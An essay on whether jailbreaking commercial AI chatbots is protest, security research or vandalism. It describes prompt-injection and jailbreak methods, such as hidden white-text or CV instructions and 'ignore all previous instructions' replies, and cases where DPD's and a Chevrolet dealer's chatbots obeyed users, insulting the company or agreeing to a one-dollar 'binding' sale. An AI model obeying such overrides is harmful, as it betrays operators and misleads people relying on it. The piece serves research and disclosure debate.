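# Whether jailbreaking commercial AI assistants is protest, security research or vandalism, and who bears the legal risk

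## What a jailbreak is and why people disagree about what to call it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI assistant to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The assistants at issue are commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, programs that take in text (the prompt) and continue it. The companies that train these models (developers) and the businesses that build assistants on them for their own customers (operators) both limit what the models will help with. Most jailbreaks consist only of text. A user words a request so that the safeguards don't catch it, often by using the product's own conventions, such as its tendency to play along with a role or to be helpful.

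In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) traced the word "jailbreak" to people who got around the restrictions on devices like the iPhone to add their own apps. Metz also described the hobby scene that had grown up around ChatGPT within months of its release. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, but that it also warns, suspends or bans users who keep sending prompts that violate its policies.

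The two positions still coexist. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both run bounty programs for certain jailbreaks. Yet probing a model for harmful outputs violates the developers' usage policies, as AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

### How companies restrain an assistant

Developers stack several imperfect barriers so that an attacker who beats one still has to beat the others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth".

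The innermost layer is the model's own training. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, which gives it a strong tendency to refuse them but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that a company gives the model before the user's conversation starts. An airline's booking assistant and a homework tutor may run on the same model, and each operator uses the system prompt to set its assistant's name, manner and permitted subjects. The system prompt may be the only layer a small operator writes itself.

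Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that screen what the user sends and what the model produces, and block the exchange when either looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only the harmless requests inside the buffer. The drawback is that the system also blocks some legitimate questions from ordinary users.

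Other safeguards apply to accounts. Developers review past use for patterns of abuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk. Developers also control who gets which model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.

The outermost layer is a contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a usage policy lists the uses a company forbids, which generally go beyond what the law forbids, and the terms of service make that list binding. The contract doesn't stop anyone from typing a jailbreak prompt, but a user who breaks the policy also breaches the terms, and the company can then close the account or take legal action.

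### Why ordinary language gets through

Security engineers faced a similar problem decades ago and largely solved it. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. On a badly built site, an attacker could type an SQL command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Engineers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that text typed into the name field can never run as a command.

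Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from the material they are meant to work on. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that when a user writes to an assistant, the software adds the user's words to the system prompt and feeds the whole to the model as one piece of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that this is a property of the technology and that nobody should expect a patch for it. A model predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. Developers can train it to give some passages more weight, but the underlying system still does not distinguish instructions from other text. A list of banned phrases does not help much either, because an attacker can keep rewording the same attack.

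David C writes about prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or operator did not intend. Courts and lawyers often use the term for jailbreaks too. Both exploit the same weakness, but a jailbreaking user has an advantage over most injectors because the user is a legitimate party to the conversation and the model should follow many of the user's requests.

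A second difficulty would remain even if a model could tell perfectly who was speaking. Many requests are harmful from one person and routine from another. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's consent, and their questions look like an attacker's. In July 2026, when Anthropic set out the limits of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. The request doesn't show either fact, so the model has to infer both from the user's account, which the user can make up.

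Training also leaves gaps in what a model refuses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a model learns when to refuse from examples, and that what it learns only approximates what the developer wanted. Better examples close some of these gaps, but not all of them.

### Five acts that people confuse

People use "jailbreaking" or a similar name for at least five different acts. An argument about it goes wrong early if one side is picturing a student with a puzzle and the other a thief with a stolen password.

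In the simplest case, a user jailbreaks their own session, using their own account and the company's chat box to get an answer the company did not want to give. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz about using a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. The same act can be far more serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans.

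Extracting a system prompt means getting the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. These are the company's own text and don't usually contain dangerous knowledge. Anthropic does not count extraction as a cybersecurity risk or try to prevent it, and it publishes its own system prompts. An operator whose system prompt contains confidential business rules may disagree.

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions for another person's model, and the victim types nothing unusual. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. Riedl tried a harmless version in 2023, adding a false statement to a personal web page in white text on a white background. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it as fact. Because this deceives whoever relies on the assistant, it is hard to defend as a quarrel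 between a user and a company.

Using stolen or false credentials is an attack on the account system and doesn't require manipulating the model, though an intruder may jailbreak the model once inside. Some companies make this distinction in their rules for reporting security flaws. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Such programs concentrate on problems like authentication flaws and access to other users' accounts.

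Publishing a method is also a separate act, and the publisher may not be the person who found it. The vocabulary for publishing comes from software security. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from a US center that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, distinguishes several practices. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, and the two agree on a date and publish together, usually without the details an attacker would need. In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, and gives the vendor less than a day's warning or none. A coordinated disclosure may become a full one if the parties cannot agree on a date. Vendors sometimes prefer no disclosure at all and use non-disclosure agreements to prevent publication.

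Finders can coordinate disclosure with a vendor only if the vendor accepts reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. The bounty programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require a non-disclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require one, and lets finders publish once they have settled the timing with the company.

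### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" covers results of very different severity. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, so what the user obtains was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with a single technique. These categories matter in practice, and the severity of a jailbreak was in dispute when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order.

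Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI requires the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. A method that meets FAR.AI's threshold only in cybersecurity might look narrow to someone who expects a universal jailbreak to work in every field.

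A jailbreak's severity also depends on more than its reach. A draft scale that Anthropic published starts with how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The post gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. That would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate as no gain.

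Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and test results so far support this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026.

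Imperfect safeguards can still make an attacker's work much harder. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the better-defended one. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported that its automated attacks broke Grok 4.5 in every field tested for $58. The same tools found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one that way would cost more than $14,000. Finding no jailbreak shows only that a model withstood the attacks tried. Five days later, Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

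A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless, so each company has to decide how many legitimate requests to block in order to make jailbreaking harder. That decision gives people who have never jailbroken anything a stake in the argument. For example, a new classifier that Anthropic trained against one reported technique blocked it in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding work.

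### Protest, research or vandalism

Some people describe jailbreaking as protest because the user turns the product's own words against the company that owns it. The Situationists, a radical art movement, called this tactic détournement in the 1950s. On this view, the protest is partly against the company's right to set the rules, so openly breaking them is a way to make the argument.

Others describe it as security research, in which outsiders find flaws the developer missed, early enough for the developer to fix them. A person who does this carefully performs a public service and should not have to fear a ban or a lawsuit.

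Still others call it vandalism or unlawful intrusion, because the jailbreaker defeats a protection they had agreed to respect, on a system someone else owns. The company pays for the repair, and other users get stricter filters.

Much of the disagreement is about authorization. OpenAI invited AISI to search for universal jailbreaks in its biological safeguards, and gave the testers prototypes of its defenses and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. A hobbyist who searches for the same jailbreaks without permission breaches the terms of service. Both may use identical techniques, but people who judge jailbreaking by whether it was authorized will treat the two cases as opposites.

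Grouping jailbreakers by the harm they cause gives a different result from grouping them by whether they had authorization, since an authorized test can leak something dangerous and an unauthorized one may produce only a basketball prediction. The harm depends on what the model produced, who could use it and whether they could have found it elsewhere.

Motive is harder to observe. Longpre and colleagues start from the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which requires a person to test solely to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote safety. Someone who publishes a jailbreak to embarrass a company doesn't fit that definition well, even if the company then repairs the flaw.

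Even officials who welcome outside reports of safeguard bypasses have not settled how public the reporting programs should be. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists this among the questions that the NCSC and AISI left for further research.

The remaining question is whether a person may pressure a company to act by publishing a jailbreak or threatening to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Publishing the method might have forced xAI to fix the problem, but it would also have made the method available to anyone who wanted the weapon.

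## The case that jailbreaking is protest

The argument that a jailbreak can be protest rests on the idea of *détournement*, French for diversion, misappropriation or hijacking. Guy Debord and Gil J Wolman, of the French avant-garde, set out the method in *A User's Guide to Détournement* (1956), available in English on the website Bureau of Public Secrets.

Debord and Wolman treated all existing art and literature as raw material for political propaganda. They held that anyone could alter and reuse any part of it without citing the source or respecting ownership. They thought the mustache Marcel Duchamp drew on the Mona Lisa was no more interesting than the painting itself, and preferred the playwright Bertolt Brecht's practice of cutting classic plays to make the performances more instructive. They admired the technique of *The Birth of a Nation* but condemned the film as racist, and suggested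 leaving the pictures as they were and adding a soundtrack that denounced imperialist war and the Ku Klux Klan.

### The rules of 1956

Debord and Wolman distinguish two kinds of borrowed material. Minor détournement uses something unimportant, such as a press clipping or an ordinary photograph, which takes all its meaning from the new setting. Deceptive détournement uses something that already matters, such as a revolutionary slogan or a sequence from an Eisenstein film, and the new setting changes what it means. A long work usually mixes the two.

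They then give four rules for what makes the method effective:

1. The element that comes from furthest away contributes most. In a collage about the Spanish Civil War, the phrase they found most revolutionary came from a lipstick advertisement: "Pretty lips are red."
2. The changes should be as simple as possible, because the effect depends on the audience remembering where the element came from.
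3. The method gets weaker as it approaches a reasoned reply, because it then becomes ordinary repartee, which also uses an opponent's words against them.
4. Simple reversal is the most direct form and the least effective. Their example is the Black Mass, which turns a Christian ceremony upside down and so keeps the values it means to attack.

The rule about distance applies to all borrowed material, and the other three only to deceptive elements.

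Debord and Wolman described détournement as "clashing head-on with all social and legal conventions" and thought this made it a better weapon in the class struggle. This is not a legal defense, because anyone who relies on it concedes that the act may break a rule and argues that the rule protects something nobody should own. A jailbreaker who breaches a company's terms of service can take the same position, but it covers only part of the case, because Debord and Wolman were writing about the ownership of words and images, and a chatbot is also a service running on someone else's computers.

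Three years later the Situationist International, the group around Debord, restated the idea in *Détournement as Negation and Prelude* (1959), also on the Bureau of Public Secrets site. They wrote that each borrowed element loses its original importance and takes on another meaning in the new whole. They thought the method was powerful because the old and new meanings were both present. An altered advertisement, for example, works only if viewers can still recognize the original.

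### From détournement to culture jamming

The method reached American media activism partly through Negativland, a band that made audio collages. On its 1984 cassette *JamCon '84*, the band used the term "cultural jamming" for altering billboards and similar sabotage. "Jamming" was radio hobbyists' slang for interrupting other people's conversations with obscenities and nonsense. Negativland's version had a more critical purpose, and a band member explains on the recording that a skillfully altered billboard makes the public think about the strategy behind the original.

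The critic Mark Dery turned the band's phrase into a theory in the pamphlet *Culture Jamming* (1993). He placed culture jamming in a tradition that includes Situationist détournement, and extended the term to pirate broadcasting, media hoaxes, parody advertising, and illegal computer hacking meant to expose wrongdoing by an institution or company. Such hacking is the closest thing to a jailbreak in the older literature, but requiring that purpose would exclude many jailbreaks.

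Some of the best examples came from *Adbusters*, a Vancouver magazine that criticized consumer culture. Dery describes its parody of an Absolut vodka advertisement, in which the company appeared to condemn itself in its own voice. The page kept the familiar bottle, but in the text the advertiser denied that its campaign had contributed to alcoholism or drunk driving, claiming that no one pays attention to advertising.

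### Why a jailbreak might qualify

A person who alters a billboard has to write the new words and paint them on. A company that deploys a chatbot has already given it a name, a manner and a strong tendency to do what customers ask, so the user only has to supply a situation for it to respond to. The chatbot then generates the criticism in the company's own chat window and customer-service voice. Debord and Wolman proposed something close to this for *The Birth of a Nation* when they suggested keeping the pictures and changing only the sound.

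The assistant's courtesy is also a fair subject for criticism. When a company replaces staff with software that produces sympathetic sentences, customers may reasonably ask whether the sympathy commits the company to anything. A written complaint can raise that question, but a jailbreak can answer it by showing that the assistant will use the same courteous phrases just as readily to insult the company, which lets anyone watching see that the courtesy was configured.

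Breaking the company's rules in this way also costs almost nothing, because a jailbreak in ordinary language needs no printing press, ladder or training in computing. Debord and Wolman considered cheapness a strength of détournement, calling it the technique's "heavy artillery".

This argument is weakest in its claim that the product has turned against its maker. A chatbot's insult is text that a user asked for. It reveals something about how the company controls its software, but it is not a confession, though a viewer who sees only the answer may mistake it for one. Few people would think that Absolut had written the *Adbusters* page, but this misunderstanding is much easier with a chatbot, and it happened in the best-known case.

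### The delivery company's chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, used delivery company DPD's chatbot to look for a missing parcel. Sky News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024) gives his account. The chatbot could not find the parcel, pass him to a human or give him the call center's number. He got so frustrated that he tried to find out what it could do.

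The customer asked for a joke, and later for a poem about a chatbot that can't do anything. ITV News' *DPD disable AI chatbot after it swears at customer* (2024) reports that he did not mention DPD in that request but that the company's name appeared in the poem. The poem lists the services the chatbot cannot provide and ends with DPD shut down and everyone rejoicing. The name probably appeared because a model told that it is DPD's chatbot will tend to use the name when someone asks for a poem about a chatbot. ITV News instead treated the poem as the chatbot's own decision to insult its owner.

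*Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) quotes several of the requests that produced the chatbot's other insults. Beauchamp asked it to express exaggerated hatred of DPD, and it called the company "the worst delivery firm in the world". He also told it to swear and to set its rules aside, and it swore while promising to be "as helpful as possible". His screenshots drew a million views within a day.

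Only the swearing was clearly a jailbreak, because DPD's chatbot had first answered that it was supposed to be polite and professional. DPD may have had no safeguard against gloomy poems. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

By Debord and Wolman's 1956 rules, the line that made the headlines is the weakest. Calling DPD the worst firm in the world simply reverses an advertising boast, and the complaints after it (slow, unreliable, terrible customer service) could come from any angry review. The swearing is more effective because it appears next to a promise to be helpful. Such promises are routine in customer service, which makes this one a minor element in Debord and Wolman's sense, and putting it beside an obscenity shows how little it means. The poem works because it changes so little. It keeps the chat window, the company's name and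 the patient tone, and most people who see it have sat through a similar conversation.

Beauchamp had a grievance from the start, but he described the episode in political terms only later. He first called it an entertaining ten minutes on X, according to *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He later told Sky News that badly implemented chatbots make customer service more frustrating and impersonal, that as a musician he was painfully aware of what AI would do to the arts, and that the tools needed effective regulation.

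### The one-dollar Chevrolet

A month earlier, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had become famous for a similar reason. Its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and came from the software company Fullpath. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars. White noticed the ChatGPT label and asked the chatbot for some code to see how general it was. The chatbot wrote it, White posted the screenshots, and other people joined in.

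*Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys* (Landymore) reports that some users got a car dealership's chatbot to explain the *Communist Manifesto*. Chris Bakke got it to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and to call the deal a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". The Decoder reports that Bakke had dictated the wording and told the chatbot to agree with the customer. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (De La Ossa, 2024). The offer was not binding, and Bakke did not get a car.

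"Legally binding offer" is a deceptive element in the 1956 sense because the phrase matters wherever it appears. Here it is paired with a playground saying, and most of the effect comes from the distance between the two, as it did with the lipstick advertisement in the collage. The *Manifesto* in a car dealer's chat window has the same quality.

However, the joke also reverses an ordinary sale without challenging anything the sale stands for. The customer who outwits the dealer is a familiar figure in car buying, and selling at a ruinous price is still selling. It's also hard to say what Bakke's exchange criticizes. Nothing in it points to a target the way DPD's poem points to DPD's customer service, though a viewer might reasonably conclude that businesses were installing software they couldn't control. De La Ossa describes Bakke as testing the chatbot's limits, and White's motive was curiosity.

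Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and got the price of a smaller car down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included, according to The Decoder. The exchange is funny as a screenshot, but if Fraser had tried to collect, it would have looked more like attempted fraud.

### Replies to suspected bots

Jailbreaking is easier to recognize as protest when the target is spreading propaganda rather than selling cars. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses people who reply to social media accounts they suspect of being automated propaganda, telling them to drop their instructions and perform some trivial task. If an account complies, everyone reading the thread can see that a language model wrote its posts.

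Day and colleagues call this an emerging form of non-violent de-escalation. They argue that people read a flood of similar, hostile posts as evidence of what a whole group wants. Platforms remove such posts slowly and incompletely. A successful reply leaves the posts up but breaks the illusion that many people agree.

They call the practice jailbreaking, but it fits the definition of prompt injection better, because the person replying is an outsider whose text is read by someone else's model. The target also differs from DPD or Chevrolet, because the reply exposes whoever runs the account. The company that trained the model may be glad to see that happen.

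Their one example is a screenshot, which they mark as unverified. In it, an account with a Russian flag that has been posting about the war in Ukraine answers such a reply with a cupcake recipe. If the exchange is real, it follows the 1956 rules better than either commercial case does, because the recipe is unimportant in itself, is about as far removed from war propaganda as lipstick is, and makes no argument.

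The claim that this builds peace is still only an argument. Day and colleagues give no figures on how often the replies work or whether they change the minds of people who see them, and list both as subjects for further research. They also point out that a bot which resists the reply may then pass for human. A person who posts a cupcake recipe as a joke can also be mistaken for a bot. Day and colleagues think a wrong accusation does little harm because it will only confuse the person, which is plausible for one reply but less so for someone with unpopular opinions who gets fifty.

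### Jailbreaks as deliberate error

Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, defends jailbreaking as a creative practice more than a political one. The article uses "artificial stupidity" to mean pretending not to know what a device is for, and so discovering uses its maker never planned. One example is the artist Micheál O'Connell, who goes through self-checkouts without buying anything and collects a receipt to prove it. Keturakis sees jailbreaking a language model as the same kind of act, one that gives users back the right to behave unpredictably and not to accept the rules.

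The evidence is a close reading of jailbreak texts from online collections where the community ranked them. Keturakis chose texts that seemed typical and did not try to count types. The more elaborate texts tell a story in which a company has chained a once-free model and the user rescues it.

Keturakis gives good reasons not to take this apparent protest at face value. These texts tend to use popular characters and plots because models have learned from a great deal of writing about them. Rebellion is in the story because it works, so it is poor evidence that the writer is rebelling. The ending is also awkward, because the model, once free of the company, must obey the user in everything and so goes "from one slavery to another". This has the same fault as the Black Mass, since the user has replaced the company as master but kept the idea that the model should have one.

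Keturakis does not think creativity excuses everything, and describes jailbreaking as unregulated and capable of a lot of harm. The article raises the question of whether the old ethical rules for hypnotists, who also worked on a mind through language, could serve as a model.

### Why people say they do it

Jailbreakers rarely say they are protesting. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each for further names. The interviewees included security testers, professors, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewees' main motives were curiosity and fun, and to some degree concern about the harm language models might do.

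Inie and colleagues attached 265 different labels to passages in the interviews. The published list includes "play", "challenge" and "popularity", but no label for protest. The labels they left uncategorized include "censorship" and "corporate motivations", so some interviewees evidently had the companies' conduct in mind. The researchers were not trying to measure how common each motive was. They interviewed only people who shared their work openly, at a time when the activity was a few weeks old.

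A larger survey had similar results. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert questioned 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Just over a quarter (231) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They could give more than one reason; 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information.

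The survey could easily have missed protest, because it offered only those three reasons. Respondents could add their own, and two did. One needed a gory scene for a book. The other said that the chatbot had misunderstood a request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". The second answer is at least a complaint about the rules, though it falls well short of a campaign. Grosse and Ebert also defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include anyone who rephrased a question after a mistaken refusal. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" might be a fairer name for most of what they found.

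Few jailbreaks count as protest if protest requires intent, but people who call jailbreaking protest can reply that it doesn't. Debord and Wolman wrote that most détournement in the culture of their time was unconscious or accidental, and that the best examples came from advertising, which nobody would attribute to revolutionary intent. What an act means depends partly on what it does and how people receive it. Beauchamp was trying to find a lost parcel, but people on X used his screenshots to mock companies that install ChatGPT-based software without understanding it.

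An audience's reception can make particular jailbreaks count as protest, but it does not show that jailbreaking in general is protest. If reception were enough, any viral jailbreak would become a protest once somebody called it one, and would stop being one once the company's press office called it a prank. The exchange itself must contain something for the audience to respond to. The DPD chatbot's poem qualifies because it lists failures that a customer had just experienced. A user who talks a chatbot into writing a violent scene for a novel has made no comment on the company, whatever other people say about it later.

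### What companies do with the joke

The Situationists worried about what they called recuperation, in which the society they attacked absorbs a subversive practice and goes on as before, sometimes at a profit. Culture jamming had this problem early. In the introduction to a 2010 reprint of *Culture Jamming*, Dery complained that *Adbusters* was selling calendars and other anti-consumerist merchandise, and quoted the critic Carrie McLaren on its $35 "toolbox" of stickers, posters and a T-shirt. Advertisers had also copied the look of culture jamming for their own campaigns. Dery wondered whether culture jamming had only ever been a "release valve" for anger that might otherwise have gone into politics.

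In less than a week, Fullpath was using the pranks on its chatbot to promote the product. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023), the company's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot produce something silly, of which 99% failed. He presented the weekend as a success for the technology, announced new measures against such attempts, and offered car dealers a free 30-day trial "in honor of the viral traffic". Business Insider noted that Fullpath could use the attempts to strengthen the chatbot's limits. The pranksters, some of whom had kept at it for hours, had tested and advertised the product for free, although the company also had to take the chatbot off the dealer's site.

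Larger developers benefit in the same way. Inie and colleagues describe how collections of jailbreaks on social media became a resource for the companies that made the models, which urgently needed people to find weaknesses. A company can use a public jailbreak to train its next safeguards, whatever the jailbreak's author intended. Bounties at least pay the finder, but those that require silence also remove the audience that a protest needs.

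Whether a repair counts as recuperation depends on what the company changes. Some jailbreakers want the company to fix the flaw, and for them a fix is a success. But Beauchamp complained that DPD's chatbot could not help him or pass him to someone who could, and the remedy DPD announced dealt with the chatbot's misbehavior. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday. At last report, the parcel was still missing. When a company stops its chatbot from insulting it but leaves the cause of the insult alone, the protest has become unpaid quality control.

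### When a jailbreak counts as détournement

The texts and cases together suggest four conditions:

1. The result depends on the product's own material, such as its persona, courtesy or sales language, and the audience can still recognize the original.
2. The new use turns that material against the company or practice it normally serves, and a viewer could say what the criticism is.
3. An audience sees it, and can see that a person prompted it.
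4. Someone presents it as criticism, or it arises from a grievance that the exchange makes visible. The person need not have planned a protest from the start.

A jailbreak that only extracts forbidden information fails the second condition. A report made under a non-disclosure agreement fails the third. So does a screenshot that cuts off the user's requests, because it presents the user's words as an admission by the company.

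| Case | Own material | Clear criticism | Audience sees the prompting | Grievance or critical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPD poem | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the requests are shown | Yes |
| One-dollar Chevrolet | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, where the requests are shown | Not evident |
| Cupcake reply, if genuine | Yes, the bot's readiness to comply | Yes, of whoever runs the account | Yes | Yes |
| Gory scene for a book | No | No | No | No |

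A jailbreak could meet all four conditions and still put dangerous instructions into circulation, because none of the conditions concerns harm. Whether breaking the rules was justified is a question for theories of civil disobedience. Protesters seldom need to extract dangerous material to make their criticism, though, and Beauchamp embarrassed DPD with only a bad poem and one swear word.

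## The case that jailbreaking is security research

The case for jailbreaking as security research starts with the limits of a company's own testing. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, but only after outsiders had found it.

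Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had little reason to fear that Anthropic would close its accounts. Independent researchers are in a weaker position, and most of the argument is about them.

### What outsiders find

Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers found in AI models after release. Some appear in languages the model saw little of in training. Others let customers remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service without being detected. Longpre and colleagues argue that in-house teams may be too small and too alike to anticipate how people around the world will use a product.

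They also worry about independence, because a company that picks its own testers can pick friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues quote a statement in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups objected to companies that "assign and mark their own homework".

Automated testing hasn't made outsiders redundant either, since FAR.AI's attack tools did not find the universal jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

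Some people now look for jailbreaks to earn money. Competitions such as HackAPrompt, first held in 2023, offer prizes for tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. 0DIN, a bounty program for jailbreaks and similar flaws, wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when another one made headlines. But 0DIN has an interest in reporting a high count, and 11 minor jailbreaks may matter less than a single universal one.

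### What fear does to the work

Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that most leading AI companies' terms prohibited much of this research. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees and had difficulty opening a new account because the company also banned credit cards and email addresses.

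Losing an account can stop a researcher's other projects, so the threat of suspension affects what people choose to study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers may pick milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and test without an account that a company could suspend. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may fear hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

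The evidence for this chilling effect comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, these people had gone ahead with safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the rules scared off entirely. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. But they also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, and nobody has measured how much research the fear prevents.

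### Two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. One, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. A company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the main US anti-hacking law (the CFAA), make no claim under the copyright rules on digital locks, and waive any of its own terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was in good faith. The promise would not stop a criminal prosecution, which a company has no power to waive.

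The technical safe harbor protects accounts. Researchers who are safe from lawsuits can still lose access suddenly, so the company would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer a transparent appeal, restore wrongly suspended accounts, and give research proposals a timely and independent review. It could not reject a project on the grounds that the results might hurt its business.

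This second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts look much like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, using access keys that the company can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. The other solution is to correct mistakes afterwards through an open appeals process.

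In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing at once if they came across other people's data.

Policies at the seven companies surveyed fell well short of this. The safe harbors that existed mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic each reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A year later, largely the same group still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside evaluators (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, *Safeguarding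 Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

The legal safe harbor has made the most progress. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims.

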